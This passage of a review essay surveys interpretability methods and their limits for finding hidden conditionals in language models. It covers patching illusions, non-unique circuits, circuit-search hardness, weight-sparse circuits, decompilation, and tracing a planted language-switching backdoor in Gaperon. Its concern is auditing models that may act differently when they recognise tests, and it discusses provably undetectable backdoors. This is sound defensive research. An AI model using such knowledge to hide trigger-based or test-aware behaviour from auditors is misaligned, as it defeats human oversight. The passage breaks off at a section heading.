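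Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new training run, and found that the stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. Many of the unstable features seem to be different descriptions of the same thing. For example, if a network stores some information in a plane, one autoencoder might describe the plane by its north and east axes and another by north-east and south-east, so no feature matches although the plane is the same. These findings are less reassuring for backdoors, because the unstable features mostly respond to rare patterns in the surface of the text, and a trigger phrase is usually such a pattern.

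Good scores also don't establish that the features are real. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which either the encoder or the decoder kept its random starting weights. When probes used the five most informative features, the partly random versions scored only 3% to 8% worse. Another version, whose decoder could move only slightly from its random starting weights, reconstructed the activations about as well as fully trained ReLU autoencoders.

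Ordinary probes provide a more practical comparison. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested probes that read autoencoder features against strong baseline probes. The advantages that earlier research had reported for autoencoders disappeared, as did some that the study itself had found before it used proper baselines. The probes that read autoencoder features also performed poorly when the test data differed from the training data. The newer autoencoders in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) clearly beat older ones on one benchmark, but improved on them only marginally across the 113 datasets of the earlier study.

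*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), however, cites research in which autoencoders worked better than ordinary probes when the labelled data were very scarce or corrupted. More importantly, a probe needs labels. Someone who suspects that a model recognises tests can train a probe on tests and ordinary tasks, and on present evidence an autoencoder would add little. But the comparisons with probes provide little evidence about whether autoencoders would help someone who doesn't know which condition to look for and so has nothing to label.

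### Patching a direction that the network does not use

Patching seems to offer firmer evidence, because it changes the activations and observes the result. However, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a single direction can produce the expected behaviour through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input to its output:

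hidden units = (*x*, 0, *x*)

output = 0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit)

Only the third unit both varies with the input and affects the output. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is always 0, though changing it would change the output.

In a run with *x* = 3, the hidden units are (3, 0, 3), and in a run with *x* = 5, they are (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit from the second run into the first gives an output of 5, as it should. Patching along the diagonal direction between the first and second units also gives 5. The first units differ by 2, and the patch splits this difference equally between the first and second units, so the hidden units become (4, 1, 3) and the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. The diagonal direction varies with the input and controls the output when patched, so it appears to meet the readable and causal criteria,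 although the network never uses it to compute anything.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The model has to track which name came first, which is a two-valued variable. They used an optimiser to search an MLP layer for a direction that would reverse this variable when patched. Earlier work had found that this layer contributed little to the task. Patching the direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer slightly strengthened that preference.

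This layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations cannot affect the output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the reduction fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. They also found a direction in the residual stream that kept most of its effect under the same test. Patching it cut the preference by 140.7%, so on average the model favoured the wrong name, and the reduction was still 127.5% after they removed the inactive part.

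Researchers can test for this illusion. If patching a direction has a larger effect than patching the whole component, the direction may be illusory, but this is not proof. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), the valid direction also had a larger effect than patching everything at its location, which gave 123.6%. Removing the inactive part of the direction distinguishes valid directions from illusory ones more clearly. The risk is greatest when an optimiser chose the direction for its effect on the output, because it can select any pathway that produces that effect.

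### Many circuits for one behaviour

Better tools would not help if several explanations fit the network equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested whether the usual criteria single out one explanation. They chose networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. XOR is a small if-else statement: if *A* is 1, output the opposite of *B*, else output *B*.

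Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits by running each possible part of the network with the rest deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for interpretations of each circuit's neurons as logic gates (such as AND or OR) that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that implement it. They tried two:

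- (*A* OR *B*) AND NOT (*A* AND *B*)
- (*A* AND NOT *B*) OR (*B* AND NOT *A*)

Both compute XOR, but through different intermediate steps:

| *A* | *B* | *A* OR *B* | NOT (*A* AND *B*) | *A* AND NOT *B* | *B* AND NOT *A* | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers tested whether a group of neurons acted as one of these intermediate steps by setting the neurons to the state that stood for a different value. The group passed if the output then changed exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms got perfect scores, and between them they fitted the network in 159 ways. One analyst could therefore report that the network checks whether either input is on, and another that it checks whether *A* is on without *B*.

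As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to fit an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are too low, because the search skipped circuits that kept most of the network. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because each task then had less spare capacity. Language models learn many tasks, so the same effect may reduce the number of explanations for them.

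Méloux and colleagues caution that their networks differ drastically from language models, and the evidence from larger models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found multiple circuits for the same task in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but concluded that these circuits implement the same function. In contrast, the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative groups of neurons were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. It also found that two standard kinds of ablation, setting neurons to zero and giving them values from another input, gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

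The answer also depends on what the analyst treats as a component. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. Circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers were consistent for a given task, but removing another task's circuit harmed performance on that task about as much as removing its own. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific to their tasks but much less consistent. An analyst who found that a few heads were essential for a model to behave differently on tests would therefore need to check that those heads weren't essential for nearly everything else the model does.

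Stricter causal tests can rule out some of the alternatives. In the earlier example, where either of two heads can trigger the gate, a circuit containing just one of those heads reproduces the behaviour. But removing that head breaks the circuit and not the full network, so only a circuit with both heads matches the network whichever head is removed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that adding interventions on single components restores a unique answer in this kind of case. With three interchangeable heads, single removals are not enough, because a circuit with any two of them would also pass. The experimenter would have to remove heads in pairs, and the number of combinations grows quickly with more redundancy.

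Another reply is that a unique explanation is unnecessary. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that complex systems have no single correct decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without deciding which level is the real one. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues made a similar reply to Makelov's illusion, arguing that the directions still let researchers predict and manipulate the model.

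This reply works better for suppressing a behaviour during an evaluation, which takes only one successful intervention, than for predicting whether a model will recognise a new kind of test. That prediction requires the right condition, not just one that fits every prompt in the experiment. Researchers can't confirm the condition by checking every input to a language model, as they could with XOR's four inputs.

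### Searches that take too long

Some of these searches are hard even for an analyst who knows exactly what to look for. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies this for multilayer perceptrons. In one of its problems, the analyst has a network, an input and a size limit, and must either find a circuit within the limit that gives the same output as the network on that input when run by itself, or report that there is none.

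Finding a circuit is harder than checking a proposed one, which the analyst can do by running it. A single layer of 3,072 neurons has 2^3072 subsets, a number with 925 digits. Adolfi and colleagues prove that many versions of the search problem are NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Keeping the network shallow does not generally remove the difficulty. For many of the problems they study, they also rule out efficient methods that guarantee a nearly optimal answer or find the right one with high probability.

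A circuit that has to work on all inputs can be even harder to find, because just checking it may require trying every input. Claims about if-else circuits cover all inputs, since they describe what the network does whenever the condition holds. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the difference in difficulty between finding a circuit for particular inputs and finding one for all inputs helps explain why some circuits reproduce a model's behaviour on the inputs tested but fail on others.

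Less ambitious searches can be fast. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as one that reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal makes the circuit fail. The circuit may contain any number of unnecessary neurons. To find one, an analyst can list the neurons in some order and look for the point where deleting one more neuron changes the output. Repeatedly halving the list locates such a point among 3,072 neurons in about 12 runs. A different order may give a different breaking point. The result would show that one neuron matters in that circuit, but not that the mechanism is localised, because the circuit may still include most of the network.

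NP-hardness also concerns the worst case. It means that any fast algorithm must fail on some networks, but these could be networks whose weights encode difficult logic puzzles, which training may seldom produce. Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it contains a defeat device, yet Contag and colleagues' tool worked on real firmware.

Adolfi and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that nobody yet knows which properties of trained networks would make the search easier. They add that failures of existing methods suggest the real problem is at least as hard. In practice, researchers use fast approximations and accept some unreliability. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that the resulting circuit can depend heavily on how researchers measure performance and how large a change they count as important. So far, the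 hardness results explain why circuit searches come without guarantees, but they do not show that a search for a particular circuit in a trained model will fail.

### Deliberate concealment

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that a trainer of certain feedforward networks can plant a behaviour that nobody can reliably detect, even with full access to the weights. The proof depends on stated assumptions about the networks' layers and inputs. Within the class of networks it covers, no future interpretability method could reliably detect such a behaviour.

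*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) points out that theorems of this type assume someone constructed the weights to hide something. In ordinary training, nobody selects the weights to defeat an auditor. The theorems therefore rule out a method that finds every planted behaviour in every network, but they don't establish how hard it is to find a conditional that training has produced.

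Khilar also cites a counterargument by Kaneko about backdoors installed by training on poisoned data. The network has to learn to recognise the trigger from examples, so training can't install a trigger that is too hard to learn. Kaneko argues that someone with access to the weights can therefore reconstruct any trigger that training can install. This would make reconstruction possible in principle, but not necessarily with present tools.

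A model that comes to recognise tests through general training must have learned the condition from its data. But to identify the same condition, an analyst needs examples where the model treats it as true and examples where the model treats it as false, and choosing them already requires some idea of what the condition is.

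## Small networks that have been turned back into programs

Some small networks contain circuits that an analyst can read as if-else statements, and researchers have translated a few whole networks into programs of several lines. The most detailed circuits come from Gao and colleagues, the OpenAI group behind the bracket-counting head described earlier. After each training step, they keep only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, which leaves about 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero in their sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few of the numbers in the residual stream, so training is less likely to spread a concept over many of them.

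Gao and colleagues wrote 20 Python tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. Their circuits consist of nodes and edges. A node is a single neuron, one number in an attention head's query, key or value, or a point where a layer reads or writes one number of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. While searching, they froze every node outside the circuit at its average value over the training text. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

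### Closing a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and likewise for single marks. As a program, this is an if-else statement: if the opening mark is double, output a double mark, else output a single mark. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on both kinds of opening mark. It acts as a quote detector.
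2. Another neuron in that layer is positive on a double mark and negative on a single mark. It acts as a quote-type classifier.
3. At the end of the string, a later attention head uses the detector as its key. It therefore attends to the opening mark and ignores the text in between.
4. The head copies the classifier's value from the opening mark to the final position. A positive value favours the double mark and a negative value favours the single mark.

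The classifier is the condition variable, and step 4 is the gate. This gate can be simpler than the earlier two-neuron version because each branch is only one token long. One signed number can raise one token's score and lower the other's, so the network doesn't have to compute two behaviours and suppress one.

Gao and colleagues describe the head's query as constant, meaning that the head looks for an opening mark whatever the current token is. Forcing the query to be constant across all the training text raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token, while removing the head's output raised it by 0.000147. The simplified description therefore misses a little under a fifth of the head's total contribution to the model.

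The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the 9 in this circuit. Because there are so few, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that an analyst could have traced the circuit without any examples of the task. That would help an auditor who doesn't know which conditional to look for.

### Brackets and variables

The bracket circuit is harder to trace. Its simplified form has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the channels it uses have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The simplified form also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with another 1,217 edges. Some of these omitted components amplify the depth signal written by an earlier layer, so Gao and colleagues removed them and scaled up the original signal to compensate. They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition, though they checked that the removed signal was close to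 a multiple of the original. They expect this circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task.

Gao and colleagues nevertheless used the circuit to predict two of the model's failures. The first was the failure on long nested lists. The second occurs because the head that measures depth averages over all the preceding text, including text outside the list. When they put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets instead of one. These predictions are better evidence than a tidy diagram, because an analyst who had misread the circuit would have had no reason to expect errors on those inputs.

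A third circuit handles a condition that depends on an earlier line of code. If the code sets a variable called `current` to an empty set, a later line should continue with `.add`, but if it sets the variable to an empty string, the later line should continue with `+=`. One attention head copies the name `current` to the place where the code assigns the value. When the name appears again, another head finds the earlier copy and retrieves the type stored there. Gao and colleagues consider this circuit only partly interpretable.

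Each of the three circuits took about a day of a researcher's time, and Gao and colleagues chose the tasks because they looked simple.

### Testing the circuits

Gao and colleagues showed that a circuit was sufficient by freezing the rest of the model at its average values, and the circuit still did the task. They showed that it was necessary by freezing only the circuit, and performance fell severely. The circuits passed both tests despite being much smaller than those in ordinary models.

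Causal scrubbing is a stricter test than freezing nodes at their averages. It replaces the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with the value it had on another, randomly chosen text. It also requires that any two values with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable. If a neuron is said to mean "this variable holds a string", swapping its values between two cases where the variable holds a string should make no difference. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully meet this standard. They argue that using averages makes performance less predictable but seldom makes a circuit look better than it is.

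They found that activation patching was an easier test to pass but gave worse circuits. In the task with sets and strings, each pair of prompts used the same variable name, so patching from one prompt to the other left the name unchanged. The test therefore missed the part of the circuit that copies the name. Similarly, if an auditor patched between a test and an ordinary task, and both involved writing code, the auditor could miss a component that responds to code.

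*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) replicates the main results but presents evidence that the pruned circuits do not reflect the models' true computations. The search favours small sets of nodes that can do the task by themselves, but the intact model might rely on something else, as in the networks with many equally good explanations. After pruning, Gao and colleagues also adjust the scale and offset of the model's final scores, and they say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. The objection applies less to the bracket circuit than to the others, because the failure on long lists occurred in the intact model.

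### The cost of sparse weights

Training and running a weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability. This is partly because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. Setting more weights to zero also makes the model less capable, although Gao and colleagues could offset this by making the model wider. They could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists this as a challenge. Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to train an interpretable frontier model this way.

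Their alternative is to connect a sparse model to an existing ordinary one. They train the sparse model alongside a set of "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at every layer. In one experiment, both models had four layers and were given a string that opened with a double quotation mark. Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's quote-type signal to its value for a single mark and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. The effect was weaker in a second experiment, which tested whether a line of code should end in a colon.

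In the experiments, the translated direction had the expected effect in the ordinary model. This does not establish that the ordinary model computes the quote type in the same steps, because the researchers trained the sparse model and the bridges to make such translations work.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second model. They approximate an existing weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices:

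*W* ≈ *AB*

Each intermediate value between *A* and *B* depends on only a few inputs and affects only a few outputs, so it can serve as a node in a circuit. The resulting circuits needed fewer connections than those from competing methods to match the original model equally well. Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. In GPT-2 small, they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices at once, after further tuning.

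### Decompiling a transformer into RASP

RASP is a small programming language with operations modelled on those of a transformer. A "select" operation scores how well positions match, an "aggregate" operation combines information from the selected positions, and other operations work on one position at a time, as an MLP does. The earlier tool Tracr compiles RASP programs into transformer weights, which gives researchers networks whose program they already know. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse and decompiles small transformers, trained by standard methods, into RASP programs.

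The method first translates the network exactly into a program. The program starts with two variables, the token at each position and the position itself. In a layer with four heads, each head adds an averaged version of each variable, and the MLP adds one more, so there are 11 variables after the first layer. Each head in the next layer can compare any of these 11 with any other or with itself, which gives 121 combinations, compared with 4 in the first layer. The program therefore grows exponentially with depth. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer network became 56 lines of code and a four-layer network became 16,201,616.

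The translation is exact only if a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream according to its size. Huang and colleagues found that they could usually make this replacement with little change in behaviour in the networks they later decompiled.

Next they shorten the program by deleting inputs to each operation, as long as the output stays close to the network's, and where possible replacing learned matrices with standard ones, such as "select positions with the same token". Both programs for the most frequent character shrank to three lines, which count how often each character occurs and give the highest score to the most common one.

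Huang and colleagues accept a program if it makes the same predictions as the network, at every position that counts, on at least 90% of test inputs. This is a reasonable standard for sorting or copying, but too weak for a backdoor, because if a trigger appeared in 1% of the test inputs, a program without the triggered branch could still pass.

### A decompiled conditional

One of the extracted programs contains several explicit conditions. Huang and colleagues trained a network on strings of opening and closing brackets, nested up to four deep. After each token, the network has to indicate which tokens are allowed next. In plain words, the program is:

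shares = the average of all tokens so far

scores = *f*(shares)

allowed = the tokens with positive scores

The first line gives the proportion of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers in the text so far. The function *f* then applies these rules:

| Next token | Condition |
|---|---|
| Opening bracket | opening share − closing share < 4 × start share |
| Closing bracket | opening share > closing share |
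| End of string | opening share = closing share |

Every string has one start marker, so the marker's share of the tokens is 1 divided by the number of tokens. After three opening brackets and two closing brackets, the opening brackets, closing brackets and start marker have shares of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. The opening and closing shares differ by 1/6, which equals the start marker's share, so one bracket is still open. After 60 opening and 59 closing brackets, the shares are 60/120, 59/120 and 1/120, and the difference again equals the start marker's share. The difference and the start marker's share shrink together as the string grows. The circuit from Gao and colleagues fails on long lists because it compares a shrinking average with a fixed threshold.

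The decompiler isolated all the if-else logic in one small component, *f*, but did not turn it into code. *f* remains a learned function, and Huang and colleagues worked out its rules by looking at its outputs on sample inputs. They could do this because *f* has only three inputs with clear meanings.

### Networks that do not decompile

The method worked only on networks that had learned a general rule. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs shorter than 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens. The tasks were either algorithms, such as sorting, or formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules.

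| Kind of task | Generalised to longer inputs | Decompiled | Did not generalise | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to the networks rather than the method. They think a network that does not generalise probably relies on heuristics that cannot be written as a short program. They add that the method may also miss a short program that exists, for example when a linear operation cannot replace layer normalisation. The method failed in this way on brackets nested up to three deep, although it worked for depths of two, four and twelve.

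This matters for test recognition because a model may identify tests from many loosely related signs, without any exact rule. Such a model could behave very differently on tests and still resemble the networks that did not decompile. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a simple RASP program could describe a whole language model, but suggest that language models may contain smaller programs for particular tasks. One of their extracted programs copies a string by finding the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and repeating the token that followed it. Other researchers have found attention heads in real language models that do this.

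### Building a network to be decompiled

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) design the network so that a program is easy to extract. In their Discrete Transformer, the residual stream is a list of separate numbers. Each layer appends its results to the list instead of adding them to existing values, which prevents the overlap that causes superposition. An attention head can only copy a value from one position to another, and each small MLP typically takes two numbers and returns one.

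Choices about what to copy and which numbers to use begin as weighted averages, so gradient descent can adjust them. During training, Zhang and colleagues gradually lower a temperature setting until each choice selects a single option. They then check whether each head copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest recent value. For the MLPs, they use symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the inputs and outputs. They combine the results into a Python program.

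One of these programs computes XOR on the last two inputs. XOR can be written as an if-else statement, as in the earlier section, but the extracted program uses arithmetic. For example, when *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, *a* + *b* − 2*ab* equals their XOR, with no explicit branch. A conditional may therefore be hard to recognise in an extracted program, even when the program is short and correct.

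Zhang and colleagues report that their method performs about as well as an earlier one for recurrent networks and also handles tasks with continuous intermediate values. They could steer the extraction towards different but equivalent programs by changing the architecture's constraints, so the program depends on the designer's choices as well as the task. The results show that training can find discrete programs when the architecture requires them, which is weak evidence that it finds them in ordinary transformers.

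### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition applies to networks that have already been trained, and it divides up their weights rather than their activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + *u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

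Each part takes the dot product of the incoming activations with its direction *v* and adds its direction *u*, scaled by the result, to the matrix's output. If the dot product is zero, the part has no effect. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that use overlapping directions.

The training procedure looks for parts that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any given input. Removing the unneeded parts, fully or partly and in any combination, must also leave the output unchanged. Since nobody can test every combination, an optimiser searches for the ones that change the output most. This makes it harder for a decomposition to succeed by relying on parts labelled unnecessary.

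Bushnaq and colleagues found that parts in the attention layers often span several heads. For example, one interaction between parts detects "it" followed by certain forms of verbs like "is". An analyst who treated single heads as the components would have found only fragments of this interaction. Bushnaq and colleagues also edited some parts by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes only the weights that process chosen inputs, because a full decomposition takes a lot of compute. The rest of each matrix goes into a single catch-all part. Vigouroux and Sharkey applied this method to a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, not counting its token embeddings. Programmers usually import the Python libraries numpy and pandas as `np` and `pd`. The model had memorised both short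 names, so it predicts `np` after "import numpy as" and `pd` after "import pandas as".

The method found 248 parts that were active on one or both prompts. Removing the parts specific to one library erased the completion for that library and had almost no effect on other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey then chose one pair of parts in an attention layer and another in an MLP layer. They swapped and rescaled the output directions within each pair and left the input directions unchanged. The model then completed numpy with `pd` and pandas with `np`, including in ordinary code. In if-else terms, they had kept the conditions and swapped the branches. They tried the swap on only these two pairs, but it is a demanding causal test because nothing in the decomposition's training rewarded parts for being interchangeable.

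In another experiment, the condition was whether a whole document is CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. Vigouroux and Sharkey extracted the 1,638 parts that the four-layer model uses for CSS, compared with 9,972 in the full decomposition. A model made only of these parts predicted CSS much as the original did but failed on other text, often predicting "the" in English. One part was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, so its activity depended on context as well as on the current token.

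Recognizing that a document is CSS is closer to test recognition than closing a string is, because no single token determines the answer. Vigouroux and Sharkey conjecture that such parts encode some information about the CSS context, but they leave the mechanism to future work. They also caution that if a network has two mechanisms for the same job, the decomposition may find one and leave the other in the catch-all part.

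### How much of the networks is readable

The string-closing circuit comes closest to meeting all four criteria. Its condition variable is readable and localised, the ablations indicate that the circuit is causal, and the variable's sign separates the two cases. The swapped completions for numpy and pandas are stronger evidence of causation, but no one has shown that the parts involved have only two settings.

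Gao and colleagues tested the two-valued criterion by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of two values. The model could often still do the task, although the results were noisy. Larger models were generally easier to convert. For a model of fixed size, more nonzero weights also helped, even though they make circuits larger. The number of nonzero weights that best localises a condition may therefore not be the number that makes it most like a switch. Some understandable nodes had more than two meaningful values. For example, one in the bracket task distinguished text outside a list, inside a single list and inside a nested list.

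*Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) acknowledges that most of each sparse network also remains unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim estimated how much in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) by examining individual MLP weights. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a Python condition describing those places. A condition might be that the previous token is a quotation mark and the current one consists of letters. They then tested on new text whether the weight mattered where the condition held and nowhere else.

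About 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in the sparse Python model passed reliably, as did about 10% in a sparse model trained on simple stories. In two ordinary models, the figures were 1.5% and 0.4%. Even a weight that passes is only partly explained, because the condition describes when the weight matters but not what it contributes.

So far, researchers have recovered whole programs only from networks with at most a few layers, trained on tasks with exact rules. The successes in language models mostly explain how a model chooses between two tokens, in models with up to roughly a hundred million parameters. None of these studies recovered a condition such as "this is a test" together with the different courses of action that depend on it. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the forum announcement of Gao and colleagues' results, asked how the approach would scale to the goals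 and principles behind important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues say in their paper that capable models might perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

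## Tracing a planted trigger from input to output

Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) planted a conditional in Gaperon, a family of French-English language models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They trained the models on 2 to 4 trillion tokens of text, including 25,600 passages that start in English, contain a sequence of three Latin words, and continue in French. Another 25,600 passages contain different Latin words and continue in German. Each passage appeared only once in training.

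Godey and colleagues then tested the triggers on 1,000 new English documents. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the French trigger switched the output to French 98.9% of the time, and the German trigger worked 98.3% of the time. Written as a program, the French backdoor would be an if-else statement that continues the text in French if the trigger is present and otherwise carries on as usual.

Gaperon is a fair first test for circuit analysis because researchers know the exact condition. They can compare runs with and without it, and measure the effect by checking which language the model is more likely to produce. The switch is harmless, so the team, most of them at the French research institute Inria, could release the models for others to study. They also planted the trigger during pre-training, so the model learned it alongside everything else. The test is easy in other respects, because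 the condition is a fixed string, which is much simpler than a condition such as "this is a test", and the model can already write French.

### Measuring the switch

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. It has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, and the trigger's three words become nine tokens. To measure the switch, they chose a set of typical French tokens and a set of typical English ones and compared the model's scores for them at the last position:

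LD = average logit of the French tokens − average logit of the English tokens

Over 100 English prompts, the median LD was −0.7 without the trigger and +5.5 with it.

They then used activation patching, which takes three runs. The clean run has the trigger at the end of the prompt. The corrupt run replaces the trigger's embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, with random noise, so the model goes back to favouring English. The patched run repeats the corrupt run but gives one component the value it had in the clean run. The component's score is the share of the French preference that comes back:

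recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupt) / (LD clean − LD corrupt) × 100%

For example, if LD is 5.5 in the clean run and −0.9 in the corrupt run, a patch that raises the corrupt run's LD to 3.1 recovers 4.0/6.4, or 62.5%, of the gap.

Random noise can damage more than the trigger. In 6 of 10 cases that Kulumba and colleagues examined, the corrupted model produced repeated characters, HTML tags or fragments of code instead of English. They therefore repeated the main measurements, replacing the noise with the embeddings of common English words such as "the" and "of". From layer 7 onwards, the two methods' recovery scores were within about 3 percentage points of each other.

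### Nine tokens into one position

The trigger spans nine positions, and only attention can combine the information at the last one. Kulumba and colleagues restored the clean residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time. Recovery rose gradually, mostly between layers 3 and 7, with the steepest rise around layers 4 and 5.

No single head was responsible. Of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6, the strongest recovered about 3% when patched alone, and the top ten together recovered 20% to 25%. None of these heads had a noticeable effect when the nine tokens were in random order, so the heads' contribution depends on token order as well as on which tokens are present.

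The exact layers are less certain. When Kulumba and colleagues restored layer 3, recovery was 1% against a background of noise but 47% against a background of English words. They attribute the difference to noise disrupting the heads in layers 4 to 7, which would otherwise build on the restored signal. They conclude that the choice of corruption does not affect the overall pattern, including the steep rise at layers 4 and 5. But with English words as the background, about half the rise has already happened by layer 3.

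Kulumba and colleagues also rearranged the trigger's words, which they call A, B and C, while keeping the tokens within each word in order:

| Word order | Switches to French |
|---|---|
| A B C (as trained) | 98.9% |
| B A C | 96.6% |
| C A B | 96.4% |
| B C A | 96.4% |
| A C B | 96.2% |
| C B A | 69.8% |

They think some heads first combine the tokens of each word, which requires the tokens to be in the right order, and others then add the three words together at the last position. Since addition gives the same result in any order, the order of the words should hardly matter. But the full reversal, C B A, fails 30% of the time, even though starting with C does no harm in C A B and ending with A does no harm in B C A. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that some later heads depend on certain words being at certain positions. Testing the six orders also doesn't show whether all three words are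 necessary.

### From the middle layers to the output

Once assembled, the signal stays at the last position. Kulumba and colleagues ran the model with the trigger and, at one layer at a time, replaced the residual stream at that position with its corrupt version. When the corruption used noise, this eliminated the preference for French at every layer they tested. When it used English words, which they tried at layers 5, 15 and 31, it removed about 95% of the preference. This result is inevitable at the final layer, because the model computes the next token from the last position alone. It is more informative at earlier layers, because later heads could have attended to the trigger again and rebuilt the signal.

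Layer 17 may do something of this kind. Restoring its attention output recovered 22% on average, though this varied widely between prompts. When Kulumba and colleagues blocked attention to the trigger's positions, layers 0 and 17 were critical. This suggests that the model still draws on the original trigger tokens at layer 17, long after the last position has a usable signal. However, zeroing the layer's attention output did not reliably stop the switch, and its role remains unclear.

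Restoring the output of the MLP in layer 31, the last layer, had the largest effect, recovering 62%. This makes that MLP the best candidate for the gate, where the trigger's signal becomes a preference for French words. Kulumba and colleagues add the 62% to the 22% from layer 17's attention and attribute the remaining 16% to smaller contributions and interactions. This sum is hard to interpret because each score comes from a separate run and the same signal passes through several components in turn.

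### Is the signal separate from ordinary French?

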